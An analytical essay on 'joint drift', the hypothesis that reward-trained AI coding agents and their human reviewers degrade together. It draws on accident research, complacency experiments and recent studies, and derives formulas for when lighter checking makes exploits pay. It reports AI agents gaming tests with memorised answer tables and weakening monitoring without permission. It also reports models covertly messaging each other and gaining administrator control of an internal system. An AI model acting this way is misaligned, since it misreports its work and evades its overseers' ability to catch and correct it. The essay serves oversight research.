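# Joint Drift of AI Systems and the People Who Oversee Them

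## What does it mean for an AI system and its overseers to drift together?

Joint drift is the hypothesis that AI systems and the people who check their work can change in ways that reinforce each other, moving them towards a failure that neither would produce alone. An AI system trained to score well may come to produce more work that scores well without being good. Meanwhile, the people checking it have other things to do and a growing record of approvals that caused no trouble, so they look less often or less closely. The idea draws on machine learning research into how AI systems game the measures of their success, and on older accident research into how competent organisations gradually move towards disaster through ordinary decisions. Researchers have measured several parts of this process, but whether the changes reinforce each other is much less certain.

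### A coding agent and a busy engineer

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and revises software over many steps with little help. Suppose an engineer asks one to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run, and gives it a written specification and a set of automated tests. Some hours later, the agent returns several thousand lines of code and reports that every test passes. The engineer, who has three other tasks open, reads the summary, scrolls through a file or two, sees a column of green ticks and approves the change.

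*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the worst version of this. The benchmark gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, each with a specification and a set of visible tests. A further set of hidden tests required nothing new but used the same features in combination. For example, a visible database test might try one kind of query and a hidden one might combine three. Whatever the model, the agents passed almost all the visible tests but did worse, sometimes much worse, on the hidden ones. One "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. It was useless for any program missing from the table, so its passing results were accurate but were no evidence that it worked as a compiler.

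Developers use rewards to train AI agents. They run an agent on many tasks, score each attempt using tests, ratings or another model's judgement, and adjust the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Most of these scores stand in for something harder to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the examples of user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and passing tests, which stands in for working code.

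An exploit is behaviour that earns reward or approval through a gap in the checking, without doing the intended task. The optimizer is whatever searches for high scores, whether a training process or a single agent trying one version after another against the tests. Reward pressure is the push from this search towards behaviour that scores well, intended or not. The difference that Zhao and colleagues measured between visible and hidden scores can capture more than exploits, since an agent that honestly failed to make its features work together would show one too. The table of memorised answers is harder to explain as an honest failure.

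The engineer is the overseer, the person or team who checks the system's work and can reject or correct it. The checking rate, *m*, is the share of the system's outputs that the overseer examines. The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that a check finds an exploit when the output contains one.

The share of actions that people check on paper can be much higher than the share of dangerous actions they stop. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. That proves little by itself, because most of the actions are probably harmless. Anthropic also had a research vendor run coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Every tester had to answer that prompt, so the checking rate was 100% on paper, but they stopped the command only 13.6% of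 the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. The 13.6% figure may well be too low for an engineer guarding a live system, because the testers had no project of their own at stake and Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic filter.

Write *x* for the exploit rate, the share of outputs that contain an exploit. The share of outputs with an exploit that nobody catches is then

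*x* × (1 − *m* × *d*).

The part in brackets is the fraction of exploits that get past the overseer. The formula assumes that exploits do not cluster in the outputs nobody examines. If an agent could predict which outputs the overseer would examine, the true figure would be higher.

### Rasmussen's migration model

The engineer made no obvious mistake that afternoon. Accident researchers faced cases like this long before coding agents existed. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, thought that investigators learn little by looking for the human error behind an accident. Rasmussen (1997) pointed out in *Risk management in a dynamic society* that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, because the people who write the rules cannot foresee every local circumstance. After any accident, an investigator will therefore easily find somebody who broke a rule. Rasmussen wanted a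 description of the forces that shape ordinary behaviour instead.

Any job can be done in many ways, and Rasmussen pictured these as a space with three boundaries. The firm fails economically if work crosses the first, and the workload becomes more than staff will accept if it crosses the second. He called the third the boundary of functionally acceptable performance. This is the boundary of safe operation, beyond which normal variation can cause an accident.

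Within this space, people keep varying what they do as conditions change. Rasmussen likened these small variations to the "Brownian movements" of gas molecules, but they are not entirely random. Workers learn by trial which methods take less effort, which he called an effort gradient, and managers create a cost gradient by pressing for efficiency. The pressure for efficiency pushes activity away from economic failure, and the wish for less effort pushes it away from overload. Neither pushes it away from the safety boundary, so activity gradually moves in that direction, which Rasmussen called migration.

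*Transgressing the boundaries*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, points out two easily missed features of Rasmussen's model. People hardly ever reach the economic and workload boundaries, because the pressures push them away from both. Nobody knows exactly where the safety boundary lies, so Rasmussen drew a separate line for where people believe it to be, with an error margin between the two. He thought safety campaigns push back against the drift, but only for as long as someone sustains them.

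For the engineer, Rasmussen's cost gradient is the pressure to ship more changes each week, and the effort gradient is the pull toward reading the summary instead of the code. A coding agent does not get tired or fear for its job, but reward pressure plays a similar role. It is probably stronger, because training selects directly on the score, while Rasmussen's workers find easier methods only by chance.

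That extension is an analogy. Rasmussen was writing about people in shipping and heavy industry, and even there he claimed only that migration was "very likely". His diagram has no units. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later turned the idea into a working simulation that reproduced the drift, which suggests the account is internally consistent, but the simulation did not measure any real firm.

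### Lapsed defences that nobody notices

The part of Rasmussen's paper most relevant to AI oversight is about defence in depth, which means protecting a hazardous process with several safeguards so that no single failure does harm. He wrote that breaking one safeguard "has no immediate, visible effect". The others still prevent harm, so nobody learns that the safety margin has shrunk. How far one actor can safely go therefore depends on which safeguards other actors have already let lapse. Rasmussen expected safeguards to decay systematically over time where pressure to cut costs dominates.

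A software team has layers of this kind: tests, the engineer's reading of the code, perhaps a colleague's review, and monitoring after release. If the engineer stops reading the code, the tests still catch most ordinary faults, and no problems appear that week. If a colleague has let the tests go out of date, no problems appear either, as long as the engineer still reads the code. Judging by results, each of them has saved work without doing any harm.

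The formula for undetected exploits shows how the exploit rate a team can tolerate depends on the share of exploits it misses. Suppose the team can tolerate one undetected exploit in every hundred changes. If it misses half of all exploits, the agent's exploit rate can be as high as 2%. If the share it misses rises to 90%, the limit falls to about 1.1%. An agent with an exploit rate of 1.5% would then go from safe to unsafe even though its own behavior hadn't changed.

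Nobody can work out how much checking is enough without knowing the exploit rate, and the team learns that rate mainly through the checking it is cutting back. At an exploit rate of 1%, the engineer could stop reading altogether and the team would still just meet its limit, but at 5% the engineer would have to catch four exploits in five.

Rasmussen's example was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that flooded and capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open. The British government's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* gives a death toll of 193. The formal investigation, published that September, had confirmed 188 deaths.

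Rasmussen mapped the decisions that led to the accident, looking beyond the human error with the doors, and found that they came from all over the business. A shipyard had added equipment that made the ship heavier, truck companies routinely sent excess loads, and passenger managers let too many people aboard, all of which affected the ship's stability. Other decisions affected how it docked. Operations managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the design of the berth forced a change in the docking procedure. They were also pressing for time, and the crew had settled into unsafe working patterns and rules of thumb. Each of these people was trying to be cost-effective in their own area, and none of them could see the whole from there. Rasmussen thought that if this slip had not triggered the accident, another normal variation in somebody's work very likely would have on another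 day.

Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, attributed Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl to the same migration under cost pressure, rather than to a coincidence of independent failures. They added that the actors who prepare such an accident are in most cases "functionally disconnected" from one another. Commercial pressure separately led the shipyard to add weight and the crew to grow careless about the doors, and the effects combined in one ship, though neither change caused the other. Rasmussen's theory therefore explains how a joint failure can build up among people who never alter each other's conduct, whereas the joint-drift hypothesis also needs the parties to influence each other.

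His evidence is also biased, because it comes largely from tracing accidents back to their causes. A firm that migrated towards the boundary and then pulled back leaves no court report, so the cases give little idea of how often migration ends in disaster.

### Common cause, one-way influence, mutual reinforcement

Someone who says that an AI system and its overseers are drifting together could mean at least three different things.

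In the weakest sense, an AI system and its overseers drift together when both get worse at once because something else affects both. Longer tasks would have this effect. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between visible and hidden test scores widened with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile, where only a tenth of runs had a larger gap, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Engineers also can't read these bigger programs in full. A company that moves its agents from making small fixes to building whole systems may therefore see more exploits and less checking in the same quarter, without either causing the other.

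A stronger claim is that one side's change causes the other's without being affected in return. The change may start with the overseer. An engineer who stops reading lets through exploits that would once have led to a correction, while the engineer's own habits depend only on workload. The change may also start with the agent. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), a study of real coding sessions by the AI research organisation Transluce, found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission in 1.9% of sessions. An agent that does this directly reduces the checking, whether or not the reduced checking then changes the agent.

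The strongest claim is mutual reinforcement, a loop in which more exploits lead to less checking and less checking leads to more exploits. Only unnoticed exploits can reduce checking, since people who catch a system cheating usually look harder. An unnoticed exploit looks like a success and adds to the system's good record, which encourages automation complacency, the reduced monitoring of an automated system that has usually worked.

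*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes one way an AI system and its overseers could drift together when developers use acceptances, ratings or the absence of complaint to train, select or judge the system. A tired overseer approves quickly and accepts any rationale that reads fluently. If the developer counts those approvals as successes, training can begin to favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next review even shallower. The paper rightly calls this a "potential" feedback loop, since it is a position paper that connects findings from many other studies and reports no system in which anyone has observed the full loop.

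### Why worse combined harm does not prove a loop

An organisation is likely to notice the total effect, which is that more bad changes are reaching customers. Suppose that over a year the share of a company's AI-written code changes that contain an exploit rises from 1% to 5%, while the share of those exploits that go undetected rises from 50% to 90%. The share of all changes that contain an undetected exploit then rises from 0.5% (1% × 50%) to 4.5% (5% × 90%).

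| | 50% of exploits undetected | 90% of exploits undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit rate 1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Exploit rate 5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |

Undetected exploits have risen ninefold, from 0.5% to 4.5%. If the agent had produced more exploits but checking had stayed the same, the rate would have risen by 2 percentage points. If checking had weakened but the agent had stayed the same, it would have risen by 0.4 points. Adding both increases to the original 0.5% gives 2.9%, which is 1.6 points below the actual figure. Those 1.6 points are not by themselves evidence of a loop, even though neither change would have produced them alone.

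The excess comes only from multiplying the two increases. The exploit rate rose by 4 percentage points and the chance of slipping through by 40, and 4% of 40% is 1.6%. The same excess would appear if the vendor had shipped a worse model in March and the company had dismissed most of its reviewers in June just to save money. Two changes can do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects without either side influencing the other, as happened here.

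The cause matters for what happens next, though knowing it doesn't help the customers. If the two changes were independent, the company can bring the undetected share back to 50% by rehiring its reviewers, and undetected exploits will drop to 2.5% and stay about there. If there was a loop, better checking should also lower the exploit rate over time, and leaving the checking weak should push both rates further up.

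Mutual reinforcement requires that each rate changes *because of* the other. Ideally, one would test this by holding checking steady to see whether exploits rise less and, in a separate trial, holding the exploit rate steady to see whether checking declines less. If a common cause is behind both changes, neither intervention should make a difference. If the influence runs only one way, one intervention should make a difference, and if the two rates reinforce each other, both should.

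Anthropic's study of paid testers comes close to testing one half of joint drift, how overseers change when the AI system does not. Each tester saw exactly one dangerous command, so the agent's side stayed fixed, yet testers were much less likely to catch the command late in a session than early on. Some of the decline in checking therefore requires no change in the AI system, unless the testers who got through fifty prompts were hasty to begin with.

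Records of ordinary work are harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code over seven months on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later part. The average number of comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so a general rise in leniency does not explain the result, and Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation. But they had no direct measure of the code's quality, and the agents were updated during those months. If the code improved, a sensible reviewer would do roughly the same thing, approving more of it with fewer comments.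 And if the reviewers did grow careless, the records don't show whether the agents changed in response.

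## Why do overseers check less as the record improves and the work grows?

An engineer who read every change from a coding agent in spring may read only a third of them by autumn for different reasons. The agent has done well so far, so the engineer may reasonably decide to spend some of that time on other work. Or the engineer may have developed automation complacency and stopped checking properly. Or the agent may now produce three times as many changes, while the engineer has no more time to read them.

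The checking rate falls in all these cases, but different changes would raise it again. An engineer who checks less because of the model's good record ought to start reading closely again when the vendor replaces the model, since the record was for the old one. An engineer who is short of time will read more when the queue shrinks. A complacent engineer may not read more in either situation.

### How much reading a clean record can save

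An overseer should check a system less as its record improves, and simple statistics show roughly how much less. Suppose the engineer picks changes at random, reads *n* of them closely and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all changes were bad, the chance of *n* clean ones in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

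(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation works well from about thirty checks upwards. Thirty clean checks put the bound at 10%, 300 at 1% and 3,000 at 0.1%. The bound is the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run at least one time in twenty. It is not an estimate of the actual rate, which may well be zero.

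The bound so far assumes that every check is perfect. If a check finds an exploit only with probability *d*, a clean run limits only the rate of exploits the engineer would have noticed, and the bound on the overall exploit rate becomes 3/(*n* × *d*).

A team can turn this into a checking rate. Take the same tolerance as before, one undetected exploit in every hundred changes, and assume the worst exploit rate that the record allows. Putting 3/(*n* × *d*) in place of *x* in the formula for undetected exploits, and solving for *m*, gives

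*m* = 1/*d* − *n*/300.

Each hundred clean checks lowers the share of changes the engineer has to read by about 33 percentage points. How soon this saves time depends on *d*, the share of exploits the engineer catches. If the engineer catches every exploit, the required share starts at 100% and reading time falls immediately. If the engineer catches half of them, it starts at 200%, so even reading every change is not enough until the record reaches 300 clean checks.

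| Clean checks so far | Share to read if checks catch every exploit | Share to read if checks catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | Even 100% is too little |
| 200 | 33% | Even 100% is too little |
| 300 | 0% | 100% |
| 400 | 0% | 67% |
| 600 | 0% | 0% |

The engineer may notice fewer than half of the exploits. The paid testers in Anthropic's study stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. An engineer who noticed exploits at that rate would need about 2,200 clean checks to lower the bound to 1%.

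The bounds that follow from the zeros in the table depend on assumptions that ordinary work often breaks. One is that the checked changes were chosen at random. An engineer who reads only the short changes has a bound only for short changes, and Zhao and colleagues found the widest gap between visible and hidden test scores in long programs. Another is that *n* counts only the changes somebody has read. An engineer who has approved a thousand changes but read fifty has a bound of 6%. The checks must also have found no exploits, because a single exploit among 300 checks raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

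Of the assumptions behind checking less, the one most likely to fail is that the agent stays the same. Suppose a team ships 100 changes a week and the engineer now reads only ten of them because the agent has a good record. The vendor then updates the model, and the share of changes containing an exploit jumps to 5%. If the engineer catches half of the exploits in the changes they read, each check has a 2.5% chance of finding one, so the first discovery takes forty checks on average. At ten checks a week that is four weeks, in which the agent produces about twenty exploits. If the engineer were still reading everything, forty checks would take two or three days, and the agent would produce about two. Some reduction in checking is sensible, but stopping altogether isn't, because the engineer would have no way of learning that the old record no longer applies.

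The number of clean checks a team needs also depends on how bad a failure would be. A team may tolerate one flawed change in 100 when the flaw is a clumsy function. If the flaw could delete a customer database, the team might accept only one in 100,000. It would need 300,000 clean checks to support that rate, which is a longer record than any engineer has with one version of a model.

### Operators who have nothing to do but watch

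People stopped watching reliable machines long before anyone wrote code with AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered process-industry operators whose manual work had been automated, leaving them to watch the controls and step in when they failed. She thought this was close to impossible, because laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

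Bainbridge thought that operators won't monitor automatic equipment effectively "if they have been operating acceptably for a long period". Adding an alarm doesn't fully solve this, because somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers had tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An engineer who clicks "approve" forty times in an afternoon can likewise do so without noticing what they are approving.

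Another part of Bainbridge's argument concerns the detection probability more than the checking rate. Skills fade without use, and operators learn a process by controlling it, so someone who has only watched for a year may look at the right display and fail to see what is wrong. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) similarly argues that as an AI system does more of the thinking, the reviewer has less first-hand command of the work and catches fewer of the system's mistakes. An engineer who stopped writing code could therefore miss more exploits over time, even while still reading every line.

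Overseers also face a problem that diligence can't solve. Companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. Bainbridge thought that when a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can check only whether its decisions look acceptable. That check misses exploits, which by definition look acceptable to whoever is checking.

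### The complacency experiments

Bainbridge reasoned from other people's research and her knowledge of industrial plants. Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested the central claim directly. Forty people used a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. Each person did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while software detected and handled most system malfunctions. The person's third task was to catch the malfunctions the software missed.

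For some participants, the software's reliability stayed the same, either high or low. For the rest, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about twenty minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching its failures.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail an experiment of the same design with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The software caught fourteen at the high setting, leaving two for the person, and nine at the low setting, leaving seven. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off centre and press a key. The experimenters had told everyone that the software was not completely reliable.

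In the first block, the groups did not differ significantly. In each of the next eleven blocks, people whose software had constant reliability caught significantly fewer failures than those whose software had changing reliability, who were soon catching more than 80%. For the last twenty minutes, the experimenters switched the software off to simulate a breakdown. The constant-reliability group then improved but still did not reach the others' level.

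The quality of the constant software seems to have made no difference. People whose software missed seven of sixteen malfunctions were about as inattentive as people whose software missed two. Anyone updating sensibly on the record would have watched the worse software more closely, so unjustified faith in a good record can't fully explain the inattention. Parasuraman and colleagues borrowed the psychologist Ellen Langer's explanation that people form an attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and each similar encounter strengthens that attitude. But with only 24 participants split between the conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between good and bad software. If the result holds for code review, an engineer could grow complacent about a mediocre agent, as long as its performance was consistent.

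The constant group was less accurate on the gauges but no better at tracking or fuel management, so any attention they diverted from the gauges led to no improvement that the experimenters could measure. The instructions don't explain their lower accuracy either, since the experimenters told both groups to concentrate on tracking and fuel.

The competing tasks did matter, however. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave people only the gauges to watch, those people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability was constant. In these experiments, complacency appeared only in people who were also busy, so it is hard to treat complacency and workload as fully separate causes. The result is also slightly at odds with Bainbridge's half-hour limit, although that limit concerns displays on which nothing happens, and these gauges showed sixteen malfunctions every ten minutes.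 Real exploits are presumably much rarer. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could still do damage when automation is 99% reliable or better, but neither experiment tested reliability above 87.5%.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that experts as well as beginners become complacent and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. The review also covered the related problem of automation bias, in which people give an automated aid's advice too much weight. They then miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, or take a wrong step because the aid recommended it. The review found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, and that it affected teams as well as individuals.

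Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) found that professional analysts deferred strongly to a coding agent. Fifty analysts worked with the agent on a realistic statistical analysis. The experimenters had randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, the merits of the options can't explain the figure. The study concerned judgement calls, which people usually assume the expert still makes. More than one answer to such a call is often reasonable, so the result doesn't show that the analysts let errors through.

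### More to read than anyone can read

A growing workload can reduce checking even when the overseer's opinion of the system has not changed. Suppose an engineer has ten hours a week for review and a careful reading takes fifteen minutes, which allows forty careful readings. If the agent produces fifty changes a week, the engineer can read 80% of them, but if it produces two hundred, the engineer can read only 20%. The engineer could instead spend three minutes on each of the two hundred. The recorded checking rate would then be 100%, but each check would have a lower detection probability, which nobody records.

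Permission prompts are an extreme case because each one is tiny and there are so many. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for clicking through so many prompts that one stops paying close attention. Users of the coding agent approved 93% of prompts in March 2026 and 97% by August. The two figures may well cover different people and different work, so the rise doesn't show that individual users became less careful.

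The same users are far less compliant when the agent shows them a plan for a whole piece of work, rejecting 39% of plans, according to Anthropic. This is surely partly because a plan offers more to disagree with, and some rejections may be a matter of taste. Still, at that rate users can't be approving everything out of weariness or blind trust. They seem to save their attention for the decisions that look worth it, which is a reasonable way to cope with too many requests, provided the dangerous step is visible in the plan.

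Many users also get rid of the permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of those who ran the agent from a command line had written a rule letting some commands run without asking. Nearly all of these users had rules so broad that the agent could in practice run anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off. In these cases, users really do check a smaller share of individual actions, by choice.

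Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but the cause is harder to identify. Tiredness or complacency could explain the drop. A good record explains it less well, because even a tester who had read fifty prompts and found them all harmless could only put an upper bound of 6% on the share that are dangerous. That risk is too high to justify approving a destructive command without checking it. The testers also missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start, so whatever caused the decline during the session accounts for only a small part of the failures.

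### Four hundred reviewers on GitHub

Unlike laboratory participants and paid testers, many of the GitHub reviewers that Yu and colleagues followed had a reputation or product to protect, because they were deciding what went into public software projects with at least a hundred "stars", GitHub's measure of popularity. The study included everyone who had reviewed ten or more AI-written changes, which gave 11,429 reviews in all.

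Between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. Requests for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the remaining reviews contained comments without a verdict. This 14.5-point rise in approval compares the two ends of the range, so it is larger than the 6.7-point rise between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

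Comments fell by 22%, and the average review shortened from 18.6 words to 13.5. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points left about half a comment less per review, while those whose approval rate hardly changed commented about as much as before.

Yu and colleagues tried to rule out several innocent explanations:

- **Easier work.** The typical AI-written change did not get smaller over the period. Size is a crude measure of difficulty, but there was no sign that the agents had moved on to trivial fixes.
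- **Better agents.** An update to an agent reaches everybody at about the same time, so improvement should follow the calendar. In the statistical model, a reviewer's own experience predicted approval and the date added very little.
- **General leniency.** In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of AI-written changes and 37.8% of human-written ones in the same projects. By June, approval of human-written changes had fallen to 29.1% and AI-written changes were about ten points ahead.

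The comparison with human-written code is the most striking of these, but it tracks a pool of reviewers month by month rather than the same individuals. Only 26 people had enough reviews in both periods for a paired comparison. The July figures for human-written code, which make the gap look even wider, come from only 207 reviews.

The main weakness is still that the study doesn't measure code quality. Yu and colleagues favour habituation because they think a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as deeply. That doesn't follow, because a good record justifies reading less, as the 3/*n* bound shows, and better code would draw fewer comments anyway.

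Experience might also have improved the agent's code. A reviewer who works with an agent for months may learn which jobs suit it and how to describe them. Approval would then rise with each reviewer's experience and depend little on the date, and approval of human-written code would not be expected to rise with it. This would fit most of what Yu and colleagues found, even if reviewers had not become less vigilant.

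However, most of these reviewers had little evidence of their own to justify checking less. The median reviewer had done 17 reviews. Even if all 17 had found no problems, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 16%, and reviewers in fact asked for changes in about one in nine early reviews. They may also have relied on what colleagues said or on automated tests.

Workload probably played some part. The median time from a proposed change to a reviewer's response rose from 3.9 hours in the early reviews to 13.5 hours in the later ones. Most of that time was probably spent waiting, so the increase suggests a growing backlog but doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading. If overload were driving the approvals, slower reviews would probably end in approval more often, but the correlation was only 0.08, which could easily be chance.

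The study is good evidence that people treat AI-written code differently as they get used to it, but I think it is weaker evidence that they become careless. A count of how many changes needed repair after approval, early and late in each reviewer's experience, would do much more to distinguish carelessness from deserved trust.

### Approving more and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions, gives mixed evidence on whether overseers check less as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the coding agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

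Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and Anthropic is right that a person can supervise well without approving every step. It also lists less flattering explanations. The product asks for approval by default, so some of the shift may come from users discovering a setting they already wanted, and experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

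The figures also compare different people. They cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

The reasons for interrupting matter more than the number of interruptions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had enough to carry on alone. Users were mostly steering the agent, which works on problems they can see as they happen. But an agent that quietly writes a table of memorised answers appears to be making good progress, so nobody has a reason to stop it.

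Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session inside Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less makes sense if the agent improved, but a Claude model judged which tasks had succeeded, so a convincing exploit could have counted as a success.

For steering, then, experienced users may well be supervising differently without supervising less. For exploits, losing step-by-step approval probably does reduce oversight, although the reduction may be small if people were approving 97% of the prompts anyway. The test with paid testers showed the dangerous command in a permission prompt, so it doesn't measure how often an experienced user watching a session without prompts would have noticed the command and stopped it.

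## What does lighter checking do to an AI system trained on reward?

When an engineer stops reading a coding agent's changes closely, that by itself doesn't change the agent's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Lighter checking can change an AI system only if the results of the checks feed into something that alters the system, such as a training run or a decision about which version to keep. In those cases, an exploit that nobody catches counts as a success, and the system is likely to produce more like it.

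### From one output to a changed policy

A model's policy is its probability of giving each possible response. Training on rewards adjusts these probabilities by comparing attempts. Suppose an agent attempts the same programming task ten times. It tries to solve the task in eight attempts, four of which pass the tests. In the remaining two attempts, it writes a table of memorised test answers, like the fake compiler that Zhao and colleagues found. The table always passes the tests, so only a further check of the code can expose it. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and no check exposes it as an exploit, and 0 otherwise.

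A common training method subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from the reward of each attempt in it. Attempts that scored above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely.

| Exploits caught | Average reward of all ten | Exploits compared with the average | Honest attempts compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| One of the two | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
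| Both | 0.4 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

If the check misses both exploits, the next round will probably contain more of them. If it catches both, the next round will contain fewer. If it catches one, training favours neither approach.

The update uses only the scores, so it is the same whether the agent set out to fool the check, misread the task or hit on the table by accident. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem as compression. Developers want many things from an answer, and a reward reduces them to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score. Training then favours whichever approach earns that score more often.

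### The break-even checking rate

Let *q* be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds and earns 1. If it doesn't succeed, it visibly fails and earns 0, so honest work earns *q* on average. An exploit earns 1 unless the overseer catches it. The chance of that is the checking rate times the detection probability, *m* × *d*, so an exploit earns 1 − *m* × *d* on average. It pays better than honest work when 1 − *m* × *d* is greater than *q*, which is the same as

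*m* × *d* < 1 − *q*.

Exploits earn more reward on average than honest attempts when an exploit is less likely to be caught than an honest attempt is to fail. To remove that advantage, the overseer has to check at least (1 − *q*)/*d* of the outputs.

| Chance that honest work succeeds | Checks catch every exploit | Checks catch half | Checks catch a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
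| 70% | 30% | 60% | Even 100% is too little |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | Even 100% is too little |
| 30% | 70% | Even 100% is too little | Even 100% is too little |

If an agent succeeds honestly 90% of the time and its overseer catches half the exploits they check, exploits earn more reward on average than honest work only when the checking rate is below 20%. Cutting the rate from 100% to 30% therefore does not change what training favours, but cutting it again to 15% makes training favour exploits. Because the first cut is much larger and has no such effect, a team could easily conclude that the second is safe too.

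On hard tasks, an exploit can earn more than honest work even when the overseer checks everything. At *q* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.5, it earns 0.5 on average, while honest work earns 0.3. The incentive to exploit is also much stronger than on easy tasks. With 15% checking, an exploit earns 0.925 on average, which is only slightly more than honest work earns on a task with a 90% success rate, but about three times what honest work earns on a task with a 30% success rate. The same overseer could therefore train an agent to do easy tasks honestly and fake the hard ones. Rogero's survey cites a benchmark with a similar result, in which models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions.

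The formula assumes that honest failures are always visible, but subtle bugs can also pass the checks, which raises the average reward for honest work and makes exploits less attractive by comparison. It also assumes that the agent can find an exploit whenever one would increase its reward. Training can't reinforce behaviour that never occurs in any attempt, so a gap in the checking may go unused for a long time. The formula also leaves out the penalty that developers often add for moving too far from the starting model, which an exploit's small advantage may not overcome. Predictable checks make the problem worse because the agent can learn to use exploits only in outputs that nobody will examine.

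The result probably depends most on the assumption that a caught exploit earns a reward of 0, the same as an honest failure. If it earns −*c* instead, *m* × *d* only has to reach (1 − *q*)/(1 + *c*). In the hard task, honest work succeeds 30% of the time and checks catch half of the exploits. With *c* = 1, a checking rate of 70% is enough to remove the advantage of exploiting, whereas without the penalty even 100% was too little. The penalty works only if checks rarely mistake honest work for an exploit, because each false accusation lowers the reward for honest work too.

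### How the result of a check reaches the agent

In training before release, the overseer is mostly a set of tests or another model, and developers look at samples. Exploits the developers miss stay in the training data. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models spent more than two months exploiting an internal software management system. They first used it to pass messages to each other and later had administrator control. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in early July 2026. The company removed the access, patched the holes and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Rogero thinks training had reinforced the habit. That is likely if the exploits had helped the models score well, but the models might have found the second route without that reinforcement.

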